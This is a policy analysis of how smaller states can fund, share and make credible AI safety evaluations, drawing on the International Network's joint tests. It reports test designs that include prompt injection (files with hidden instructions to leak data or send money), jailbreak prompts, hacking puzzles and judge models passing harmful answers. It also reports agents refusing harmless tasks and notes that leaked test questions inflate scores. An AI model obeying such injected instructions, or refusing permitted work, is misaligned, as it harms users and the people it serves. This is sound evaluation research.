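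Malaysia opened a National AI Office in December 2024 to coordinate policy, a few months after publishing voluntary guidelines on AI ethics. It has also pushed for cooperation on AI safety in Southeast Asia. South Africa published a national policy framework in August 2024, but Okolo and Raji leave the country out of their list of 13 African countries with an AI strategy or draft policy in July 2025, perhaps because the framework was only a first step towards one. South Africa's research groups are further ahead than its government. The University of Cape Town and the Human Sciences Research Council contributed to the African safety agenda by Segun and colleagues.

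### Universities and independent groups

In several middle-income countries, outsiders have tested systems that no government was checking. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found three academic audits of commercial face and speech recognition in India. All three showed that services which did well on Western test data did much worse with Indian faces and voices. The group LibTech India analysed tens of millions of wage payments under India's rural employment scheme, which uses the national identity system, and documented delays and rejected payments, broken down by caste.

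Outsiders can audit a government system only if they can get the data. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records, but was denied access and could publish only its method and its findings on human rights. In Argentina, campaigners went to court to challenge a facial recognition system in Buenos Aires that was supposed to look only for fugitives. In 2022, experts appointed by the court found that officials had used it to run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the court declared the system unconstitutional.

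Kenya has several places that could house testers. In December 2025 JKUAT, a public university near Nairobi, opened an AI centre, which serves as the national AI hub. The centre joined a UN-supported network of AI centres on four continents in July 2026. The African Centre for Technology Studies, a Nairobi think tank, has started an AI institute for research, policy and training (Mboyah, *Kenya’s Inaugural AI Institute to Advance Innovation, Research*). The think tank also reviewed the safety report by Bengio and colleagues, so somebody there already follows AI safety. The JKUAT centre and the institute both have much broader aims than safety, and a minister who wanted evaluations would have to pay for them specifically.

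### The proposal for an African institute

Segun and colleagues think the continent needs an AI safety institute of its own. Only 26.8 per cent of the African states they had data for showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Their plan has five parts:

- policies that protect the rights of the people most exposed to economic harm from AI
- an African AI Safety Institute
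- public education about AI
- an early warning system, with tests in more than 25 African languages
- a yearly forum on AI safety and security at the African Union

They give examples of harms that a distant institute could miss. During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and automated accounts spread false stories that worsened ethnic tensions. OpenAI later found and banned accounts belonging to a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments about Ghana's presidential election. An African institute would have had little chance of seeing this campaign from outside the company, but the institute's staff could have judged better than OpenAI's what the comments meant to Ghanaian voters.

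The language tests are the easiest part to start because they don't depend on 55 governments agreeing where to put an institute. AfriGuard already covers ten African languages through universities and a volunteer network. An institute would be more useful for work that grants rarely fund, such as repeating the tests whenever a developer releases a new model.

Eswatini, with just over a million people, launched its own AI standards centre in 2026. The centre aims to help African businesses adopt AI and rely less on outside assessments, according to Omelo, in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*. It is too early to judge whether it will achieve these aims.

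### Budgets, computers, people and donors

Some of these governments already spend enough on AI to pay for a small testing team. Half of one per cent of Brazil's $4.25 billion AI plan is about $21 million, or $4 million a year. Even if oversight gets only half of that, it could pay for five five-person teams at about $363,000 each a year. India's safety allocation would pay for one such team if India stopped using it to fund the 13 projects. This supports Galdon Clavell and Magaard's claim that the main problem is what governments choose to fund. The claim holds less well for Kenya, where AI funding is often only a target.

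Budgeting is also slow. Kenya's bill requires the Commissioner to prepare spending estimates at least three months before the financial year, which starts in July. A Commissioner who took office in May would miss that deadline and might wait 14 months for a first regular budget, while several generations of AI models came out. The bill allows donations, which could fill the gap.

Computing power gets much of the attention. Kenya's AI strategy needs 152 billion shillings (about $1.2 billion) by 2030, half of it for infrastructure, Citizen Digital reports. Africa does lack infrastructure. Okolo and Raji report that 37 per cent of people there use the internet, compared with 67 per cent worldwide. But a small testing team might spend $43,000 on renting chips, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the infrastructure budget in Kenya's strategy. A government therefore doesn't need to wait for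 its data centre before hiring testers.

Qualified people are harder to find than chips. Kenya's Commissioner would need a master's degree, ten years' experience in a field such as AI governance or data protection, and ten years in management. Few people anywhere meet all three conditions and also know how to test a language model. A state commission would advise on the pay of the Commissioner and staff, so the office might not be able to match private salaries. Korea exempted KIST from civil service rules partly to avoid this problem. Judging by the 400 proposals, India has a much larger pool of researchers, but most of them lack grants.

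Donors pay for much of what exists. Foreign grants and multinational companies provide most of the money for AI research in Kenya, according to the International Science Council (2026). Without this money there would be far less research, but the funders also influence what gets done. Germany's development agency paid Eticas for 13 assessments of AI systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Eticas adapted its method to the agency's programme, and the assessments were less extensive than its full audits. Eticas also audited a Latin American system that matched job seekers to vacancies, but neither that report nor the one on the child-welfare system was published. A ministry that pays for its own audits can keep them secret just as easily, so the contract should specify, before work begins, who may publish the results.

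## Which tasks can states share?

Suppose a set of tools for testing AI costs 8 units to build, and using it in one country costs another 2. Ten states that each build their own pay 100 in total. If they build the tools once and share them, they pay a total of 8 plus ten times 2, or 28. When n states split the cost of building the tools equally, each pays 2 + 8/n.

| States sharing | Cost to each |
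|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 2.16 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few partners. Going from one state to five saves each state 6.4 units, while going from ten to fifty saves each only 0.64. More members also mean more meetings and disagreements, so a fairly small group may be cheapest.

Each of the ten states still has a reason to let the others pay for the tools. If the other nine build and publish them, the tenth pays 2 units instead of 2.8. But if all ten wait for the others, nobody builds anything. If testing is worth 6 units to each state, none of them would spend 10 to do it alone. Without an agreement, then, none of them tests, although sharing would leave each one 3.2 units better off.

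A rich state can build what it needs and give it away, as Britain did with its testing software, Inspect. Other states can then use the software, but it was designed for British priorities. States can also barter, with each contributing what it can do cheaply. Kenya can check a test's Kiswahili translation for much less than Singapore can, and Singapore already has the software and staff to run the test.

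### The International Network

The International Network's joint tests work partly by barter. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out plans to share research, test models together, agree on how to interpret the results and help countries "at all levels of development" take part. All four plans include "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so they commit members to little.

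Before that meeting, the European Commission had described a more ambitious goal. It hoped members would eventually reach "complementary testing", which presumably means dividing the work so that they don't all test the same things. Members would then have to trust one another's results.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the Network's name and made Britain its coordinator, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. In July 2026, they met again in Seoul and completed their first guidance for evaluators.

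The Network published three joint tests in its first nine months. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues searched for later ones and had found none by October 2026 (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). Singapore and Korea published a test of office agents in June 2026, but it involved only those two members.

### The first two joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first test in October and November 2024, on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They mainly wanted to find out how to work together. They used school mathematics problems and a reading test in which some questions have no answer. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the report by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, acknowledges that both were probably too easy for current models. The American institute also ran a test in 14 languages, and the model did much better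 in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

Singapore led the second test, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025. It covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and their staff marked the answers in languages they knew. On average, they found 85 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 per cent of the other's. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* does not identify which model received which score.

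A third model also marked the answers. Its marks differed from the human markers' about 19 per cent of the time in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu. It often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful advice. For example, someone asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of another person's hair. The tested model mentioned legal concerns but explained what the test would need, and the third model accepted the answer.

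### The test of agents in July 2025

The third test was the largest. Nine members took part, but the United States did not. It had two halves, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both halves.

Singapore led the first half. It gave agents simulated tools, such as email, and 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding another person's chat history. In others, the user made a harmless request but a file contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. A third group was harmless but easy to get wrong, such as posting tweets from a file when one of them contained a password. Most tasks came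 from public benchmarks, but Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud, including phishing and impersonation.

| | Larger closed model | Smaller open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | about 46% | about 23% |
| Lowest and highest pass rate by language | 33% and 57% | 14% and 35% |

These rates look alarming partly because they include cases where the agent did no harm but refused a harmless request or couldn't work the tools. Such failures were common. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks.

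Agents could also seem safer than they were because they lacked skill, as in the AfriGuard tests. The Canadian team found that agents often started a harmful task in Farsi but only partly finished it because they could not use the translated tools. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

Two other models rated the agents' behaviour, and their ratings differed from the human markers' in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the language. The differences were generally greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one task, the user wanted to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and both models rated the request harmless. The human markers also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

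Britain led the half on hacking, working with the EU's AI Office and Australia. They tested two open models on 119 puzzles, with ten attempts at each, and varied the settings to see what changed the score. The choice of puzzle set mattered most. Changing the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference, and doubling the limit of 2.5 million tokens hardly helped. The British institute later found that the best models it tested could do far more with 50 million tokens, so shared advice about settings can go out of date quickly.

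Kenya, Canada and Korea helped to analyse the results, and some of the most useful findings came from reading the logs. One puzzle's instructions gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's. Institutes that share a set of puzzles will agree on a wrong score if a puzzle contains a mistake and nobody reads the logs.

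### Do two institutes get the same answer?

In the first joint test, the American institute measured 96.4 per cent on the mathematics problems, Britain 94.8 and Singapore 89.9. When the three compared their code and logs, they found that they had set different limits on the length of an answer and used different methods to extract the final number from it. Singapore corrected its score to 96.2.

The scores on the reading test ranged from 73.3 in Britain to 82.7 in the United States. Both scores were right for the prompts used. The institutes had deliberately written different prompts, and the Americans had spent more time improving theirs.

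Singapore and Korea later made a more demanding comparison, described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). Each country's institute wrote six office scenarios and built its own system for running all 12. In one scenario, an agent had to send minutes to a business partner without revealing that the company was thinking of suing that partner. Both institutes ran every scenario ten times with each of three models. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and safely.

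| Model | Singapore's scenarios, run by Singapore | Singapore's scenarios, run by Korea | Korea's scenarios, run by Singapore | Korea's scenarios, run by Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

The table is more encouraging than Baek and colleagues suggest when they stress how hard it was to reproduce the scores. In five of the six pairs, the two scores are within five points of each other, and the models come in the same order whoever ran the test. The scores in the sixth pair are 23 points apart, more than chance would normally produce in 60 runs each. A ministry that required a success rate of 50 per cent would have accepted Model B on Singapore's evidence and rejected it on Korea's.

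There are two reasons not to make too much of the agreement. The institutes used the same judge model and marking criteria, so they would share any errors in these. They also disagreed about which model was most accurate in the Korean scenarios when they used a more lenient measure, the share of individual requirements that an agent met.

A small state can therefore use a foreign test to tell a much better model from a much worse one. When a score is close to the limit the state has set, it should be more careful and ask for the logs or a second institute's result. Complementary testing is harder to justify for agents, because if only one institute had run Singapore's scenarios, nobody would have known that Model B's score was in doubt.

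### Regional groups, Britain's offer and the UN

Small groups can capture most of the savings from shared tools. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) argues for such groups for a different reason, which is that no middle power can build everything it needs. Liu wants a few countries with different strengths to depend on one another in a balanced way. Most of Liu's examples are supply chains, such as the French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies that make parts for optical chips. The idea also suits testing, as long as a country can offer something other than technology, such as native speakers or hospital data.

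Southeast Asia is a natural place to try sharing tasks. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, has been setting up an AI safety network, which Malaysia promoted as the group's chair in 2025. Singapore could provide software and trained testers. Its neighbours could provide access to languages and products that Singapore can't easily study, and a test in Malay would be useful in several of those countries. The region's policy of not taking sides between the United States and China may make it easier to use models and methods from both. The network would show its value by running a joint test in which at least one member other than Singapore ran the models.

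In April 2026, after Britain's institute had tested Mythos, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work on AI security with other middle powers, such as France, Germany and Canada. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), many countries wanted to learn from the institute. Britain can teach its methods at little cost, and the Network published its guidance in July. But Britain may not be able to share what it learns under confidential agreements with developers, and its access to a model doesn't give other countries access. The countries Kendall named are also rich enough to employ their own testers.

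The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lets states share the work of reviewing existing research, but it does not test models. Its assessments could help a ministry that has nobody to follow the field, but an official who must decide this week whether to replace a model needs something faster. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, doubt that the UN has the speed or technical capacity to keep up with AI, and note that it generally can't override governments.

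On 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the UN General Assembly to explore a framework convention on AI safeguards. In such a treaty, states first agree on principles and institutions and can settle the details later, as they did with climate change. He also suggested an international body to set technical standards. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports that he gave the UN's telecommunications and nuclear agencies as examples. That week Singapore had also joined more than 20 countries and the EU in a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that called for binding government oversight of frontier models.

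Agreement on inspection looks unlikely for now. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States has no incentive to restrict its companies by treaty, and that China can't accept outside access to its models' weights. They expect rapid progress only after a crisis, much as new nuclear safety rules followed the Chernobyl disaster, and advise governments to have treaty texts ready. States could more easily agree on common standards for reporting accidents or describing tests, since these don't require anyone to hand over weights. A treaty could give small states a vote on those standards. But it would help train evaluators only if it came with money, and states that need testers next year can't wait for it.

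### What pools well

States save more by sharing a task when more of its cost is in the part they can share. Suppose a task costs each state 10 units, so ten states working separately pay 100. If shared tools account for 8 of those units and local use for 2, the states pay 28 together and save 72 per cent. If the tools cost 2 and local use costs 8, they pay 82 and save 18 per cent.

| Task | How well it pools | Why |
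|---|---|---|
| Methods and reporting standards | Well | One good version can serve everyone |
| Software and general test tasks | Well | Copies are free, but mistakes spread with them |
| Training | Well | One expert can teach several teams, if they get to run tests |
| Results on a model's general abilities | Fairly well | They apply in many countries, but depend on the version and method |
| Tests in a particular language | Among states that speak it | Others have little use for the results |
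| Tests of national networks and services | Badly | Each state has different systems and must protect the details |
| Secret findings | Among a few trusted governments | Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely |

Language tests are an intermediate case, because countries that share a language may have different laws and customs. Iran, Afghanistan and Tajikistan all use forms of Persian, and French is an official language in 27 countries. For the second joint test, Canada's institute translated prompts into the Hong Kong dialect of Cantonese, but it judged the models' answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the model to breach the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was legal there. States that share a language can share the translation, but each has to check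 what counts as a harmful answer.

Tests of national infrastructure are hard to share for a similar reason. A method for testing whether an agent can break into a bank will work in many countries, but each country has to supply its own copy of the bank's network. If the agent finds a way in, the central bank should tell the people who can fix the flaw before it tells other governments. It can share the method in the meantime and describe the flaw once it is fixed.

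### Are the poorer members only an audience?

Critics of pooling worry that rich states will do the real work while poorer ones watch. Adan and colleagues checked this by recording what each of the ten members did in the three joint tests. In every test, the institutes in charge also ran the models. Only Kenya and Canada had no record of running a model in any of the tests.

Kenya did some of the work in the second and third tests. In the second, its team marked and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In the third, it wrote the ten fraud tasks, helped to analyse the hacking logs and co-authored the report. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own system and scored them by its own rules, and nothing in the public record shows that Kenya has the right to repeat the test. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources also does not list Kenya among the members at the July 2025 meeting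 in Vancouver, where the Network published the results. Adan and colleagues report that Kenya has an AI safety institute with a permanent team, which is more than other accounts report, but they found no evidence that the institute has its own computing power.

Canada's government could easily have paid for the runs, which suggests that poverty is not the whole explanation. Canada and Kenya may both have chosen to specialise in languages. Adan and colleagues worked from published reports, so they can't tell whether Kenya asked to do more.

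The computing would have been affordable in any case. Running Kenya's ten tasks once on both models in all nine languages takes 180 runs. This would cost about $330 at $1.84 per run, the average price that one group of researchers paid for agent tests. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects. One, by the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI, needed only about 20 hours on high-end chips. A South African team tested models in five local languages on university computers and paid cloud services, with no outside funding. These two teams designed their own studies and controlled the resources they needed, and they were the only ones that Adan and colleagues judged highly independent. Control over resources and independence are linked partly by definition, since they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

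The objection is therefore a good criticism of how the Network has divided the work, but it gives little reason for every state to work alone. A team that only marks answers misses some of the most useful practice, such as finding out why a tool fails or how a different prompt changes the score. But without the joint tests, Kenya would have had no large test in Kiswahili to mark, and the other members would have had no Kenyan fraud tasks.

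Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models, lead and score at least one part of the test, and be free to publish separately and reuse the material. In the next joint test, Kenya could run and score the fraud tasks while Singapore checked a sample. Kenya would still need to keep its testers employed between exercises. All twelve African projects relied on temporary resources, such as grants and computing credits, and none had secured the means to repeat its work on each new model.

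## What makes an institute's findings credible?

Suppose Kenya's central bank receives two foreign reports on the same AI model. One team found that the model can break into a payment system, and the other found that it can't. The bank can't repeat either test, so it has to judge the teams, which it can do by asking each of them four questions.

| Part of credibility | A question an outsider can ask |
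|---|---|
| Competence | Has another team repeated one of your tests, and did it get a similar result? |
| Independence | When did you last publish something that your ministry or a partner company disliked? |
| Openness | Can I see your method, your uncertainty and a list of the tests you haven't published? |
| Consequence | Who had to respond to your last serious finding, and what changed? |

A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. Korea's institute, for example, had tested 42 models before it began to publish detailed results, and until then outsiders could hardly judge how good the tests were.

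### Competence

The best evidence of an institute's competence comes from having a second team repeat its work. In the International Network's first joint test, Singapore found a mistake in its scoring only after the three institutes compared code and logs.

If nobody has repeated a test, the bank can still learn something from how the team reports it. In the reporting advice from Canada's institute, ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On similar questions, it could plausibly score anywhere from 74 to 89 per cent. If another model gets 87, the four-point difference has a margin of error of about ten points, so a team that declares the second model better has misread its results. For results in Kiswahili, the bank should also ask how often the automated judge agreed with people in that language. Adan and colleagues want joint tests to check automated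 judges separately in each language.

Good reporting is better at exposing a weak team than at proving a team is strong, because testers can report everything correctly and still have elicited the model's abilities poorly. Since an evaluation can't prove that a model lacks an ability, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, the bank should scrutinize the team with the reassuring result more closely.

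### Independence from companies

Adan and colleagues call evaluators independent if they can use their own judgement and report what they find without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers and model access. An outsider can check whether a team chooses which models to test, whether it needs permission to publish, and whether a company could withdraw its computing or model access because of its findings.

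Few teams can easily show that they are independent of the companies whose models they test. African researchers designed Uhura, a test of scientific knowledge and truthfulness in African languages, and used it on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI gave them free credits, and several co-authors had ties to a model provider. Nothing suggests that this changed the results, but a company can stop giving credits at any time. Adan and colleagues regard a charitable grant as safer because the team controls the money until the grant ends.

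Evaluators in rich countries have similar problems. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), developers usually invite or pay them, and have reportedly restricted what they could see and given them very little time. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates the problem when it says that safety claims rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they choose. Britain's institute also tests models, and no company chose it as a supplier, although companies do choose which models to submit to it. The paper proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators so that they no longer depended on the companies they assess.

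A state can reduce this dependence without building a clearinghouse. Its testers can do part of their work on open-weight models they download, and they can use public money to pay for ordinary accounts. Adan and colleagues also mention calls for a "safe harbour", which would protect researchers who probe models in good faith from being sued or losing their accounts. A legislature can provide the legal protection at almost no cost.

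### Independence from the government

A government that has promised voters great things from AI may not welcome bad test results either. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of AI in policing, argues that an evaluator must be independent of the companies, the police, and the parts of government that have staked their reputation on productivity gains. Otherwise officials will use safety tests to justify decisions they have already made.

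Several of the new institutes answer to a government body that also funds AI models. Korea's science ministry oversees the institute and pays for the Korean models it tests. India's AI programme supports both the safety institute and a large consortium of model builders. An engineer at India's institute who found a serious flaw in the consortium's model would be giving bad news to the people who paid for the model.

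Moving the testers to another ministry may not help much, because most ministries now want to use AI. Limiting what officials can hide is more practical. An institute can announce each test before it starts, with a date for publishing the result, so that a missing result is obvious. Even Korea's list of 42 models without scores was useful in this way, because anyone could count the missing detailed reports. For models the government has paid for, a foreign institute could run some of the same tests. This would also help with a problem the policing study raises, that a country with one expert evaluator may have nobody able to check its work.

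### What to publish and what to withhold

ISED wants evaluators to describe the test and its limits, and to disclose any relationship with the developer. How much technical detail they give should depend on the reader, and ISED distinguishes three audiences. For a test of whether a model can break into a bank, evaluators might divide the detail like this.

| Information | Public | Trusted governments and institutes | Developer |
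|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, uncertainty, model version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Funding and ties to the developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts that got round the safeguards | No | Yes, over a secure channel | Yes |
| The unpublished test questions | A description and invented examples | If they need them | Preferably not |

Test questions need protection even when their content is harmless. Once they are online, they can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have memorised the answers. ISED recommends publishing only some of the questions and comparing a model's scores on the published and private ones. Suppose an evaluator divides 200 questions at random and publishes half. If a new model gets 90 per cent of the published questions right and 70 per cent of the private ones, it was probably trained on the published half, because chance would rarely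 produce a gap that large.

When a test runs on a developer's own servers, the developer can see the questions even if they have never been put online. An institute that wants to reuse its private questions should get a written promise that the developer won't train on them.

ISED doesn't set a deadline for publication or specify what happens if a company objects. Without such rules, a company can delay an embarrassing result by asking for more time. Software security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. An institute could adopt a similar limit and withhold only the details that would still help an attacker.

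Governments can also stop publication. In June 2026, officials told the American testing body to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo, which cites the Wall Street Journal. US Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the body continue publishing where possible (Budd (2026)). He argued that its findings help researchers and companies, and praised it for warning the public about security flaws in Chinese models. Both evaluations his letter cites were of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. A reader in Kenya or Brazil may find them accurate but should want equally detailed reports on American models.

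### Twenty jurisdictions, and one evaluation body with powers

A finding can be correct, independent and public and still change nothing if nobody has to respond to it. The best evidence on how common this is comes from an August 2026 mapping by Schwab and colleagues, which covers rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions: four in Europe (the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Switzerland), four in the Americas (Canada, Brazil, Peru and Chile), three in Africa (Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa), two in the Middle East (Israel and the United Arab Emirates) and six in Asia and the Pacific (South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, Singapore, India and Australia). Schwab and colleagues chose the 20 for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read, and they warn against generalising to other states.

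Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills that defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or that addressed risks specific to such systems. They found 101 documents. They coded each section on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions or incident reporting as one provision, recording who had to do what and whether the law required it. If they found nothing in one of these areas after a complete search, they recorded an absence. An AI model, Claude Opus, proposed much of the coding. A researcher checked each entry against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction. This produced 382 provisions and 205 absences.

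Of the provisions, 136 concerned evaluation or verification. The categories below overlap.

| Evaluation provisions | Number out of 136 |
|---|---|
| Allow or require self-assessment | 90 |
| Give the duty to an organisation that uses AI | 43 |
| Give the duty to a provider | 40 |
| Allow or require an independent third party | 30 |
| Give the duty to a national authority | 30 |
| Create an institution or programme without requiring any test | 23 |
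| Are in binding law | 6 |

Only four of the six binding provisions require evaluations. The first covers developers of the riskiest models under the EU's AI Act, and the second covers developers under Korea's Framework Act, although Schwab and colleagues also write in the same paper that only the EU binds developers in this way. The third requires the EU's AI Office to check certain systems itself, and the fourth requires audits of AI used in Brazil's courts.

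Self-assessment has some value because a company knows its own product best. But the company also designs and grades the tests, and most of the provisions don't state what would count as failing. Only two provisions mention tests of uplift, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do.

Eleven of the jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. Only three other bodies created specifically for AI have any enforcement powers. Two are in the Emirates, and the third, Kenya's AI Commissioner, exists only in the bill that a Senate committee rejected in October.

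Schwab and colleagues conclude that these countries lack authority rather than technical capacity. Their data support the claim about authority better than the claim about capacity, because they recorded each body's legal powers but not its staff, budget or skills. They also coded what documents require, which can differ from what people do. For example, a Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". They also based their categories partly on the EU's own law, which made the EU likely to look the most complete.

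### Should the testers be able to punish?

One reason to give an institute enforcement powers is that companies can otherwise ignore its warnings. Britain's institute, for example, can't make a company change a model. Enforcement powers also bring deeper access. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed draft EU rules that would let the Commission's evaluators examine a model's weights, the computers it runs on, and anything else the developer's own employees can reach. A company is unlikely to give a small foreign institute that much access voluntarily.

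A company risks a fine when it admits a weakness to a body that can impose one, so its engineers would probably let the lawyers answer the questions. The director of Korea's institute promised at its opening that it would not be a regulator. India is taking a similar approach to accidents. Schwab and colleagues report that India's planned incident database carries no threat of penalties, and that a committee on AI in finance recommended tolerance towards firms that report problems promptly.

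There is little evidence on whether enforcement powers make companies less willing to cooperate with an institute, and nobody has compared similar institutes with and without such powers. Companies cooperate with Britain's institute, which has none, but they may do so because its staff are good at finding flaws. Anthropic offered the EU access to its hacking model about two months before the AI Office's powers to fine were due to start, so the prospect of fines didn't prevent cooperation.

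A small state can avoid much of the dilemma by having its testers investigate and letting a regulator that already licenses banks or hospitals decide what to do, including whether to punish. Schwab and colleagues found that guidance from financial supervisors has unusual force because the firms already answer to them. In the Emirates, for example, a bank that ignores the central bank's AI guidance risks its licence, even though the guidance isn't formally law. The regulator should have to reply to each serious finding in writing by a fixed date, even if it decides to do nothing. Companies might still be wary of testers who report to their regulator, but they would know in advance which findings get passed on.

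This doesn't work for a flaw in the frontier model itself, because the developer usually holds no local licence that the state could revoke. Schwab and colleagues suggest that states could send their records of serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which has powers over the developer. They add that the Office is short of resources and that the stronger partner in such arrangements tends to set the agenda. Even so, sending the Office a well-documented report costs a state almost nothing.

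### Did dropping "safety" change the work?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that the mandate of Britain's AI institute shifted twice in 15 months, from AI safety in general to national security, and that its new name took the concerns of civil society groups out of its scope. The claim about scope may be slightly overstated, since the institute's grants have also covered AI's risks to society.

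The American body's work has changed less than its name. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The latest name follows President Trump's order in September 2026 that agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies have yet to do so.

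FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a project with the company Scale AI that began in February 2025 and continued through both changes of name. The project produced a test of 600 questions on chemistry, a subject the government chose. Scale tried it on about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that the information could be misused. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance for measuring how much models help their users. Both projects are recognisably safety work. The order to stop publishing, which came between the two renamings, did more than the renamings to limit what other countries could learn.

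The International Network is harder to judge. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reports that members presented dropping "safety" from the name as a "re-focus" on testing methods. The network's joint tests were already mainly about methods, so the shift may be small.

A government worried that a future minister might narrow an institute's work should use the founding law or charter to list the risks the institute must study. Outsiders can then compare that list with what it tests, whatever the institute is called.

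### What a poor state can do first

Of the things that make findings credible, openness takes the fewest resources. A team of five can publish its funders, planned tests and methods from the first month, using a free reporting template such as the American one that ISED recommends. Mistakes in its early reports will be embarrassing, but foreign colleagues will be able to correct them.

Independence costs little extra money but requires politicians to give up some control. A three-year budget for a five-person team in a middle-income state would be about $1.1 million, based on the costs estimated earlier. Three annual budgets would total the same, but a minister could cut the second one after an unfavorable report.

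A government can start to give findings consequences through its own purchases. A health ministry can promise not to pay for an AI system until the ministry has replied in writing to the testers' findings, which requires no new law or regulator.

Competence takes longest to establish, and a poor state should prove it in one narrow area first, such as testing chatbots in its main language. A team could complete a reporting template without being able to do the work, which would be another case of isomorphic mimicry. To guard against this, the team could ask a foreign university to repeat one of its tests each year. Running the model on a test of 385 short tasks would cost about $700.
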